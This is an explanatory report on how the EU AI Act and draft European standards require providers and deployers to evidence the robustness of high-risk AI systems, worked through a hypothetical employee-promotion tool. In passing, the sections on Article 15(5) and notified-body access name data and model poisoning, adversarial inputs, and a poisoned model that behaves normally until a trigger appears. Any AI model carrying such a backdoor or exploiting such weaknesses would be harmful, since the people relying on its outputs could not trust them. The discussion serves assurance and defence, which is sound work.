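# Evidence that an AI system is robust: what regulators ask of those who build it and those who deploy it

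## What robustness evidence is, and who has to produce it

Robustness evidence shows that an AI system still works acceptably in difficult conditions, such as when an entry contains a typing error, a sensor fails, the people it judges differ from those in its training data, or someone attacks it. The evidence consists mostly of test results, design records and data that companies collect while the system is in use. Regulators of cars, medical devices and banks already ask for some form of it.

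The broadest law on the subject is the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), adopted in 2024. Like older European laws on toys and medical devices, it requires anyone who wants to sell a product to show first that it meets certain standards. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), the Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal) and applies most of its demands to high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

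### A tool that scores employees for promotion

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), uses a few hypothetical systems to explain the Act to companies. One is a tool that evaluates employees on a series of parameters and proposes whether each should be promoted. The proposal also helps determine the pay for the new post. AESIA places the tool under point 4(b) of the Act's Annex III, the list of sensitive uses that count as high-risk. Point 4(b) covers decisions on promotion and dismissal, the assignment of tasks, and the monitoring and evaluation of workers. Suppose that a software firm builds such a tool and a large employer buys it.

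The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of official guidance with worked examples, explains that such systems are classified as high-risk because they may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. In its examples, a system that scores a law firm's associates on billing hours and responsiveness to email, and uses the scores to assign client work, is high-risk. A system that grades employees' quizzes in voluntary training, and only gives feedback to the employee, falls outside point 4(b). The software could be much the same in both cases, because the classification depends on how the employer uses the score.

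### Did the system withstand disturbance when someone tested it?

Article 3 of the Act, which sets out its definitions, does not define robustness, accuracy or cybersecurity. It does define "performance", as the ability of a system to achieve its intended purpose. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies for the system, including the context and conditions of that use. These definitions are taken from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the amended text.

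Robustness can be defined as a system's ability to keep its performance when inputs, surroundings or components contain errors or depart from what its designers expected. A technical report on neural networks, as Tamponi and colleagues summarize it, goes further and describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no system could do if the phrase is read literally. Tamponi and colleagues argue that the word means little until someone has settled what has to stay stable (the "robustness of what") and which disturbances it has to survive (the "robustness to what").

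For the promotion tool, what has to stay stable might be its ranking of candidates, or the share of its proposals that a panel of experienced managers would accept. The disturbances might include a missing appraisal, a misspelt job title, or a department head who marks everyone harshly. To set how much change is tolerable, Tamponi and colleagues use the system's measured performance under standard conditions as the baseline. The tester then decides how far performance may fall below it, and should allow less where mistakes do more harm, as in clinical decisions. An auditor cannot use a statement that the tool "is robust" if it specifies none of this.

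Accuracy is the narrower idea of how often, or how closely, the outputs are right. It is hard to measure for a promotion tool because no one can look up who deserved the job. The builder can only compare the tool's proposals with a stand-in, such as past decisions or later appraisals, and past decisions may contain the discrimination that worries the Commission. A robustness test has the same weakness, because it can show that the tool's answers are steady without showing that they are good.

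According to AESIA's companion guide on robustness (2025), robustness is meant to preserve, over the system's whole life, the accuracy that the provider measured in training and testing. This applies above all to inputs that were absent from the training data but fall within the system's field of use.

Article 15 describes cybersecurity as resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. This overlaps with robustness. Researchers commonly distinguish natural robustness, which concerns disturbances that arise on their own, from adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs crafted to mislead the model. The Act deals with crafted inputs under cybersecurity. The boundary is not always clear. An employee who learns which phrases raise the score and fills a self-assessment with them is manipulating the input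 deliberately, but is not really a hacker.

### Is the system now running still the one that passed?

Every test result applies to one version of the software, in one configuration, under conditions the tester chose. The employer will use the promotion tool months or years later. Even a good test report therefore does not show whether the system producing scores today is the one that was tested, or whether it is still operating within the conditions the test covered.

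A system has "runtime integrity" if it is the system that was assessed, no one has altered it without authority, and it stays within its assessed limits. This is a working term that does not appear in the AI Act.

The promotion tool could lose this property in several ways. An overnight update from the software firm might replace the component that reads appraisal forms. An administrator at the employer might lower the cut-off score without approval. Or the employer might change while the software stays the same. If the employer takes over a competitor whose managers write appraisals in another style, the tool receives inputs unlike those in the tests. If the employer starts to value experience running remote teams, the same personnel file ought to lead to a different answer. These last two cases are examples of drift, a change over time in the inputs, or in their relation to the right answer,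 that can degrade a model whose parameters have not changed.

The distinction matters because the evidence differs. A version log or a checksum (a short code computed from a file, which almost certainly changes if the file does) can help establish that the software is the same, but neither can reveal drift. Statistics on incoming appraisals can, though they do not establish which software scored them. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which turns the Act's requirements into a list of technical checks, also treats stress testing and drift detection separately. The stress-testing check covers whether the system has faced extreme loads or unusual cases. The drift check covers whether the provider has mechanisms to monitor changes in the data and has evaluated how the system behaves under them. The readings such a mechanism gives in a particular workplace are separate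 evidence.

Several provisions of the Act come close to addressing runtime integrity, but none of them specifies a proof of which software is running at a given moment. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. A "substantial modification" is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. "Post-market monitoring" is the provider's collection and review of experience from use, so that it can correct faults.

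### Provider, deployer and operator

The AI Act divides the work mainly between two parties. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. For example, a consultancy that pays a subcontractor to write a promotion tool and sells it under its own brand is the provider. Other laws usually call this party the developer or manufacturer.

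A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority in its own work. In the example, the deployer is the employer. AESIA points out that the promotion tool may have several nested deployers if a company outsources its personnel management. An employer that builds a tool for its own use is both provider and deployer.

In the Act, "operator" covers providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors and the authorised representatives of foreign providers. This is broader than its everyday meaning of someone who runs the system, so a duty on "operators" can fall on a company that has never run it.

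The provider has most of the duty to produce robustness evidence. The deployer has fewer duties, mainly to follow the instructions, monitor the system in use and keep records. This division partly reflects what each of them can observe.

The software firm has access to the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its outputs), the training data, and the test results, including those of versions that failed. In its worked example for the promotion tool, AESIA has the provider create validation data not used in training, set a threshold for each property it wants to guarantee, and store its experiments with the matching version of the model. An outsider could not reconstruct any of this from the finished product.

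The employer can see the personnel files that go in and the scores that come out. Only the employer can observe the local consequences: who got the job, how they did in it, and which office complained that its people are never promoted. The software firm learns of these only if the employer passes them on. AESIA also wants the deployer to have dashboards that display the robustness metrics, but the provider integrates them into the product. The employer therefore sees the measurements the provider chose to take, and cannot easily check them against the weights or the original tests.

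Sometimes the provider also lacks some of the information it needs. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's compliance and software teams to design a tool that screens job applicants. The design uses another company's general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as a large language model) without further training. The firm that builds the recruitment tool is legally responsible for the finished system, but the company that made the model holds much of the technical information the firm needs to prove compliance. Punzi and colleagues find that this lack of information also affects the deployer, who struggles to oversee the system. They chose this as the most challenging case, and a promotion tool that runs on the provider's own small statistical model would not have the problem.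 But they also report that market pressure pushes firms towards the newest outside models, so the problem is unlikely to stay rare.

### How a provider shows that it complies

A provider shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements through a conformity assessment, which it must complete before the system goes on sale or into use. For some systems, the assessment must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated for this work. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, are currently the only Annex III systems whose assessments involve notified bodies. The builder of a promotion tool therefore assesses its own product.

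That makes it important to know what counts as enough, but the Act's provisions on robustness set general objectives without metrics or thresholds, as Tamponi and colleagues observe. The EU's usual solution is a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard. Once the standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law. An authority can still challenge a provider that follows the standard, but it has to overcome that presumption. Without a standard, a provider must choose its own tests and defend the choice.

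The standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023. The two bodies missed a first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. One harmonised standard, on quality management (how a provider organises its work), came out in October 2026. The rest, including anything specific to robustness, were still in development.

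### When the rules apply

The delay eventually led the EU to amend the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk rules had been due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the stand-alone uses in Annex III, and a year later to AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those deadlines, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

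The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, the promotion tool among them;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

In the recitals, which set out the reasons for a regulation, the European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to standards that were not ready and to member states that were slow to set up national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment. They judged that keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs by more than it was worth. The law firm Cooley regards the missing standards as the main reason stand-alone systems received 16 extra months. Providers have more time, but Lewis Silkin notes that the underlying obligations have not changed.

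The amended Act's high-risk rules apply to systems already on sale when these dates arrive only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explain that this works by type and model, so one unit lawfully sold in time is enough to cover later copies. If the software firm sells its promotion tool to one customer in November 2027, it can keep selling the tool to other employers without a conformity assessment as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, because their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. For a private employer, whether the high-risk rules apply can therefore depend on whether the tool's design has changed significantly, and software firms revise their products every few weeks.

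## What a provider must prove before sale under the EU AI Act

Once the high-risk rules apply, the software firm must show that its promotion tool meets Article 15 before selling it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed this duty but did not change Article 15, Article 9 on risk management, or Annexes IV, VI and VII, which cover the technical file and two assessment procedures. It did change several surrounding provisions, mostly for smaller companies and for AI inside regulated products.

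### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects throughout the system's lifecycle. That level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art (what competent developers can currently achieve), both of which the provider must consider under Article 8.

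Compliance with the lifecycle requirement is hard to prove before sale because most of the lifecycle hasn't happened yet, but the provider can present a plan for monitoring the system after sale. The Act makes this post-market monitoring plan part of the technical documentation. The amendment requires the Commission to issue guidance on the plan, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules start to apply to the promotion tool.

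Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to "encourage" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but sets no deadline. Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the tool's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. It does not mention robustness, but Article 13 does. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's edition, the instructions must also give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. The software firm might have to tell the employer, for example, that rankings become unreliable when two appraisals are missing.

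Paragraph 4 of *Article 15*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's web edition, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. For example, a manager might upload the wrong year's appraisal, or the payroll system might change its job codes overnight. Read literally, "as resilient as possible" is stricter than "appropriate", since a provider can nearly always add another safeguard. But Article 8 applies to both phrases, so the system's purpose and the state of the art presumably limit what a provider must do.

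Under the same paragraph, providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Redundancy means having a second way to do the job if the first fails. If the component that reads appraisal forms crashes, the tool might switch to an older component or, under a fail-safe plan, withhold the score and send the file to a manager. Either would be better than counting an unread appraisal as a zero. An untested backup is weak evidence of robustness, so *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* includes a check on whether the provider has deliberately injected faults into an environment that resembles live use.

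Paragraph 4 also has a rule for systems that keep learning after release, because their outputs can shape the data they learn from later. Suppose the promotion tool favours people from the sales department. Those people get bigger teams and longer lists of achievements, and the tool then learns to treat a sales background as a sign of promise. The provider must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of such feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, and must mitigate any that remain. The rule does not apply to a tool whose model is fixed at release, although its past recommendations can still appear in the personnel files it reads.

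Paragraph 5 deals with cybersecurity and lists several weaknesses particular to AI:

- data poisoning, in which someone manipulates the training data, perhaps by inserting false promotion records;
- model poisoning, in which someone tampers with a pre-trained component, such as a language model the firm downloaded to read appraisals;
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err;
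- confidentiality attacks, which might extract a colleague's salary from the model;
- model flaws, which the article does not explain.

Providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for such attacks, but only "where appropriate". For example, a firm that trained its whole model from scratch has no pre-trained component to protect and can say so in its file.

### What becomes evidence

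Article 9 requires a risk management system that operates throughout the product's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the product as intended, estimate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, add any risks found through post-market monitoring, and adopt measures against them. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", in practice by the provider.

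Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The provider defines these itself, in advance. For the promotion tool, a threshold might be that in at least 95% of test cases, deleting one appraisal moves a candidate by no more than three places in the ranking.

The provider must also consider how its measures affect one another. If it makes the tool ignore unusual phrasing so that employees can't game it, the tool may get worse at reading appraisals by managers writing in a second language. Similarly, in Punzi and colleagues' compliance checklist for recruitment tools, the provider has to consider whether its cybersecurity measures affect the other requirements.

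The results go into the technical documentation. Annex IV sets its minimum contents, which include the metrics for accuracy and robustness, the main characteristics of the test data, the cybersecurity measures, the test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. A later reader can use the dates to check whether the firm fixed its threshold before it saw the results, and which version of the tool it had at the time.

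| Evidence | Provision | What it contains | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management file | Article 9 | Risks, measures, and thresholds set before testing | None |
| Technical documentation | Article 11 and Annex IV | Metrics, test data, test logs, signed and dated reports, monitoring plan | Existing simplified form for small firms extended to small mid-cap firms (the next size up); Annex IV itself unchanged |
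| Quality management system | Article 17 | Procedures for design, testing, changes and monitoring; who is responsible | Proportionality rule now mentions small mid-cap firms |
| Instructions for use | Article 13 | Tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; known limits | None |
| Declaration of conformity | Article 47 | The provider's formal statement that the system complies | None |

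The quality management system in Article 17 is a set of written policies and procedures that must state which tests the firm runs before, during and after development, how often it runs them, and how it manages modifications. Where harmonised standards are missing, or the firm does not apply them in full, the system must also set out how the firm will meet the requirements instead. These documents can show that the firm tests in an orderly way, but not that a particular test was any good.

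The declaration of conformity, which also contains no test results, makes the provider answerable for the claim that the system complies. *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment*, an online guide, describes it as a written, machine-readable document for each system. According to the guide, the provider must still affix the CE marking (the mark on products that meet EU rules) and register the system in an EU database before sale.

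The provider must keep the technical documentation, the quality system documents and the declaration available to national authorities for ten years. The employer receives the instructions for use, but the Act gives it no general right to see the test logs.

The original Act already let small and medium-sized firms present the Annex IV material on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The amendment extends this option to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the small and medium-sized category. Many makers of promotion tools are probably small enough to use the form. The Commission's design will determine whether the form captures enough detail to judge a robustness test. The amended Article 17 still requires these firms to keep the degree of rigour necessary for compliance.

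### Should the Act have set a number?

The checklist by Punzi and colleagues includes the question of which numerical threshold corresponds to an appropriate level of robustness. The Act does not set one. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) criticise Article 15 for leaving the required level unclear.

They also point out that the choice of metric can make a model look more robust than it would on another measure. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 50 merit promotion according to the provider's proxy for merit. Under normal conditions, the tool identifies 40 of the 50 and wrongly proposes 10 others. It makes 20 mistakes, so its accuracy is 98%. When some appraisals are missing, it identifies only 20 of the 50 and again wrongly proposes 10 others. It now makes 40 mistakes, so its accuracy falls only to 96%, even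 though it finds half as many of the employees who merit promotion.

In the same test, the disturbance lowered the tool's accuracy by two percentage points and its recall (the share of deserving candidates found) from 80% to 40%. A provider that reported only accuracy would leave out the much larger fall in recall. If the firm had set its threshold at a loss of "no more than three points of accuracy", the tool would pass.

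There is still a good case for leaving a numerical threshold out of the statute. The Act covers job promotion tools, exam scoring, medical devices and toys, which don't share a metric, so no single figure would make sense for all of them. A two-point loss of accuracy might be trivial in one product and lethal in another. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* relates the Act's idea of risk to the principle of proportionality and to ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a concept from safety regulation. Under ALARP, a company has to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth, and that point differs from one product to the next.

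On this view, the intended purpose and the harmonised standards have to determine the required level of robustness. Nolte and colleagues discuss both, and offer their analysis to help those drafting the standards. Tamponi and colleagues, who also find the robustness provisions under-specified, want context-sensitive standards.

This reply is a convincing defence of how the Act is drafted, but a less convincing description of a provider's position today, because the robustness standards do not exist yet. When they arrive, they could specify how to measure robustness without setting the level a system must reach.

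### Where robustness ends and cybersecurity begins

Nolte and colleagues also object to how Article 15 treats accidents as a matter of robustness (paragraph 4) and attacks as a matter of cybersecurity (paragraph 5). The line between them is unclear, and legal scholars do not always keep to it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), for example, discusses Article 15 using "robustness" to mean a system's ability to keep working as intended when users or third parties deliberately try to get around its safeguards.

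The employee who fills a self-assessment with phrases that raise the score does not clearly fit under paragraph 4 or paragraph 5. Paragraph 5 concerns "unauthorised third parties", but this employee is entitled to submit a self-assessment. Paragraph 4 concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly from interaction with people, and a deliberate trick is not obviously any of these. The firm could reasonably test for the problem under either paragraph, or, with some bad faith, omit it from both.

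Whether a provider treats a problem as one of cybersecurity or robustness can also affect what proof it needs. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for products with digital elements. A high-risk AI system that falls under that law and meets certain conditions counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. The amendment put this rule in the AI Act itself, in Article 42(3). The recitals limit it to requirements that the product's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers. There is no comparable rule for robustness. So a provider that treats phrase-stuffing as an attack may be able to rely on that declaration, while one that treats it as a robustness problem has to show under the AI Act that its system withstands it.

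### Who checks the evidence

Article 43 specifies who assesses the system. Providers of the stand-alone systems in Annex III, except biometric systems, assess their own systems under the procedure in Annex VI.

Different rules apply to biometric systems, which include remote identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Their providers may choose between self-assessment and a notified body if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, which the Commission can issue as a substitute. Otherwise they must use a notified body under Annex VII. *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, an online copy of the provision, lists the situations that require this: no standard or common specification exists, the provider has not fully applied the standard, the provider has not applied an existing common specification, or the standard was published with a restriction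 (in which case the requirement covers only the restricted part). Providers can choose any notified body, but a market surveillance authority fills that role for systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions.

Because the standards are still missing, a company that sells face recognition has to let an outsider examine its robustness evidence. The maker of the promotion tool assesses itself whether or not a standard exists.

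AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device that reads scans, falls under Article 43(3). The manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes Article 43(3) before the amendment, when it imported only the parts of Annex VII on checking the technical documentation. The amended version adds assessment and later surveillance of the quality management system. If a system falls under both a listed product law and Annex III, the product-law procedure now applies.

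Some product laws let a manufacturer do without an outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards. The amended paragraph keeps that option only for a manufacturer that has also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. No manufacturer can meet that condition unless a standard or common specification covers robustness.

On this route, an AI component counts as high-risk only if product law already requires a third party to assess the product. Jacobs and colleagues argue that this classification does not adequately consider risks specific to AI. Lawmakers sorted the products by their ordinary hazards, and an otherwise harmless product may contain an AI component that fails in unfamiliar ways. They also doubt that several of the procedures borrowed from product law suit AI systems. Jacobs and colleagues work for the German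 Accreditation Body, which assesses and monitors the private bodies that do this kind of checking, but they write in their own name. Their objection now applies to more products because the amendment moved machinery into the group of product laws, with vehicles, to which the AI Act's own assessment rules do not apply. The Commission is to write corresponding requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

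### What a notified body may open

Under the procedure in *Annex VII*, which the European Commission publishes online, the provider applies to a notified body with its technical documentation and quality system documents, and the body examines both. Where relevant to its task, the body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if necessary.

The notified body may require the provider to supply more evidence or carry out further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the body, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. This is the only point in the pre-sale procedures where the Act provides for someone other than the provider to repeat a robustness test.

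Access to the model is harder to get. The body may examine the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary, it has exhausted all other reasonable ways to verify conformity, and it makes a reasoned request. Laws on trade secrets and intellectual property still apply. Many robustness tests hardly need this access, since the tester only has to feed in altered inputs and check the outputs. Access matters more for detecting a poisoned model, which may behave normally until an input contains a particular trigger.

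If the system passes, the body issues a certificate, which must contain the data needed to identify the system and, where applicable, information that allows for its control while in use. This comes fairly close to runtime integrity, because an inspector can compare that information with the running software, but Annex VII does not prescribe a checksum or any other technical means of doing so. If the training data fall short of the requirements, the body refuses the certificate, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

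The notified body's powers continue after sale. It audits the quality system periodically, may enter the premises where the provider designs and tests its systems, and may run additional tests on systems it has certified. The provider must also tell the body about changes that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and the body decides whether those changes need a new assessment.

### How many notified bodies are there?

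It isn't clear how many notified bodies EU states have designated under the AI Act. States must notify the Commission of each one, so a figure should exist, but the EU's amending regulation does not give it. National arrangements for conformity assessment were late, which helped to postpone the high-risk rules and suggests a shortage of notified bodies.

The delay starts with the national authorities that designate these bodies. States were supposed to have their authorities in place by 2 August 2025, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that some had not formally done so a week before the deadline. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* also reports that some states are behind in appointing the bodies that accredit assessors of AI medical devices.

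Even a total count of designated bodies would be only a rough guide to capacity, because the new Annex XIV limits each designation to certain kinds of product and technology, identified by codes. A body designated only for toys could not assess a face recognition system. There are separate codes for emotion recognition, for systems that process images and video, and for emerging technologies such as AI agents.

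The amendment temporarily allows notified bodies that already assess regulated products, such as medical devices, to assess AI systems in those products if their existing designation covered certain requirements on competence and independence. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. The amendment makes no such allowance for stand-alone biometric systems, although their rules apply eight months earlier than those for medical devices. If neither the standards nor the notified bodies are ready by December 2027, there could be no lawful way to put a new biometric system on the market.

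The amendment also increases demand for notified bodies. When the same company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, the Commission is in many cases responsible for any third-party assessment, and it must delegate that work to notified bodies.

### Can self-assessment reveal a weak test?

Annex VI governs the promotion tool's conformity assessment. SpringLex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, an online copy of the text, sets out three checks. The provider verifies that its quality system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements. It also verifies that the tool's design process and post-market monitoring are consistent with that documentation.

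Suppose the firm tests for missing appraisals by deleting one appraisal at random from each of 1,000 complete personnel files. In 97% of cases the candidate moves by no more than three places, above the 95% threshold the firm set beforehand. The engineer responsible signs and dates the report.

The test is weak because appraisals rarely go missing at random. They are missing for people who took parental leave, had a long illness or joined through a takeover. These people may lack two or three appraisals in a row, and the test provides almost no evidence about how the system handles their records.

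Annex VI would not expose this, because the tool passes all three checks. The quality system has a procedure for robustness tests, and the firm followed it. The documentation contains a metric, a threshold and a result above the threshold. The design process matches the documentation.

A careful reader inside the firm could still catch the flaw at the second check. Article 10 requires test data to be sufficiently representative, including of the people the tool is meant to be used on, who include employees back from leave. But Annex VI does not require this reader to be independent of whoever designed the test, so the person who assumed that appraisals go missing at random may also decide whether that assumption was reasonable.

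Self-assessment is better at finding faults in the record, such as a test that nobody ran, a report on an older version of the tool, or a threshold written down after the results came in. A firm has a reason to look for these faults because an authority may ask for the file at any time in the next ten years.

A notified body might handle the weak test better, since it could ask for a run with several consecutive years missing, or do one itself. But it might not think to do so. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the EU system for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so there is no track record to show whether notified bodies do better. Still, an outside assessor did not write the test and has no deadline for shipping the product.

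After the sale, the employer may notice that people back from leave never get promoted and tell the software firm, but by then the tool will already have passed people over. As part of post-market monitoring, the firm must feed such findings back into its risk management system. An authority can also demand the technical documentation and examine the firm's test.

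## How robustness is tested: European draft standards and Spain's guidance

As of early December 2026, no harmonised standard sets out how to test an AI system for robustness. Providers can draw on European draft standards, an international series on neural networks (models built from layers of simple calculations) and a Spanish guide with no legal force. Following these may help a provider defend its tests, but it creates no presumption that the system meets Article 15.

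### Where the standards stand

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces EN 18286, a standard for quality management systems and the first written to support the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, the two standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

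iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, a catalogue entry with extracts from the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, lists clauses on verification and validation, changes to AI systems and post-market monitoring. These govern a provider's procedures, not the quality of any one test.

The most important draft here is prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). AESIA expects it to become the foundational standard for assessing both, though its current status is unclear. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, gives the draft an edition date of January 2027, but its abstract describes a document about transparency. DIN also lists two projects that began on 4 August 2026, Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness, the latter without an abstract. The committee may be moving accuracy and robustness out of Part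 2, or someone may have posted the wrong abstract. DIN does not explain how the parts relate.

The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is easier to describe because iTeh Standards reproduces its contents list and introduction. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five weaknesses in Article 15(5), from data poisoning to model flaws. A clause on testing covers red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs and leaks of confidential data. It also covers acceptance criteria and what testers should assume the attacker knows. That assumption matters because an employee with a copy of the model can attack it more effectively than one who has only heard that "stakeholder" raises the score.

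The draft is intended to provide objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate. But if a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another and justify it in the technical documentation.

| Document | Subject | Stage | Cited in the Official Journal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published July 2026 | Yes, October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Draft | No |
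| EN 18229-4 (planned) | Accuracy | Project begun August 2026 | No |
| EN 18229-5 (planned) | Robustness | Project begun August 2026 | No |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029, Parts 1 to 3 | Robustness of neural networks | Report (2021), standard (2023), draft (December 2025) | No |

Outsiders have trouble following this work. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raises this with the Commission in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 27 November 2026). Tamponi and colleagues point out that copyright also restricts access to finished standards, which leads researchers to use other definitions of robustness.

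### AESIA's six steps

AESIA wrote its robustness guide for a Spanish pilot scheme in which companies and authorities tried out compliance together. The guide breaks an assessment into six steps:

1. Decide how robust the system has to be and in which respects, and choose metrics.
2. Plan experiments, using statistical, formal or empirical methods, or a combination.
3. Run the experiments and record the datasets, outputs and results.
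4. Analyse the results against the metrics from step 1.
5. Interpret them across all the experiments and over time.
6. Decide whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, return to whichever step could correct the problem.

In the guide's example, the provider of the promotion tool finds no suitable formal method, so it combines statistical and empirical ones. It analyses the results with AUC and lift. AUC is the probability that the tool ranks a randomly chosen deserving candidate above a randomly chosen undeserving one. Lift compares the share of deserving candidates among the tool's top choices with their share among all employees. Both measures depend on the proxy the provider uses for "deserving".

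AESIA also considers employees with incomplete files, the group that the random-deletion test in the previous section missed. In its guidance, the provider assumes that anyone's file could be missing information. The tool alerts staff to employees whose files contain less information than average, and it produces a second ranking that fills the gaps with estimates based on colleagues with complete files. This is a clear improvement, but the method still relies on the assumption that people with gaps resemble people without them, which may be wrong for someone returning from two years of sick leave.

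Step 6 of the guide tells the provider to repeat the process until the system reaches its goal, which raises the chance that an inadequate system passes by luck. Suppose a system that should fail has a 5% chance of passing any one test. A provider that runs up to ten independent tests and stops at the first pass has about a 40% chance of getting one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Reusing the same test data creates a different problem, because engineers gradually fit the system to those cases.

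A provider can avoid both by holding back a final dataset and using it only once. AESIA does not require this, but an inspector could use the experiment records in its example to count the failures before the pass.

### Which kind of steadiness?

AESIA describes several properties that a robust system may need. One is reliability, which means the consistency of repeated measurements. Four others also appear in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), the draft of Part 3 of the international series.

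Stability means that the output stays the same when the input changes in a specified way. A system that labels complaints as true or false is stable against typing errors if the errors do not change its labels.

Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes. AESIA's example is an insulin pump, whose dose can vary with its readings but must stay within the manufacturer's limits. A change of a point or two in a promotion score could likewise be acceptable.

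Relevance concerns which inputs drive the output. The promotion tool might give very steady scores because it mostly measures the length of each appraisal, and managers rarely change how much they write. A stability test would not expose this. To check relevance, a person usually has to look at which inputs influenced a result and judge whether they should have. The ISO/IEC draft warns that these judgements are subjective and hard to generalise from one input to the rest.

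Reachability applies to systems that act repeatedly on their surroundings, such as robots. The tester checks whether the system's decisions can lead it into a given state, which may be a goal or a failure. Each action affects the next input, so the number of possible sequences grows quickly. The draft recommends statistical sampling only where the range of outputs is small enough to cover properly.

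### Local and global robustness

Testers can check these properties locally, around particular inputs, or across everything the system might receive. AESIA's example of local robustness is an image classifier that recognises a car and must still recognise it in a picture rotated by up to five degrees.

In mathematical terms, let x be an input and f(x) the system's output. The system is locally robust at x, within a distance ε, if

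**f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε**

Here d is the distance between two inputs, such as the angle of rotation between two pictures or the share of words that differ between two texts. This formula tests stability. To test sensitivity, the tester replaces its equation with |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ, where δ is the largest acceptable change in the output.

A system that labels every complaint "true" satisfies the definition, because the definition doesn't require answers to be right. The definition also assumes that the right answer stays the same throughout the neighbourhood. A car rotated by five degrees is still a car, but deleting "not" from a witness statement can reverse its meaning.

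"Every" is a demanding standard. Replacing exactly ten words in a 200-word complaint, with each replacement drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, can produce about 2 × 10⁵⁶ different texts. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test one by one.

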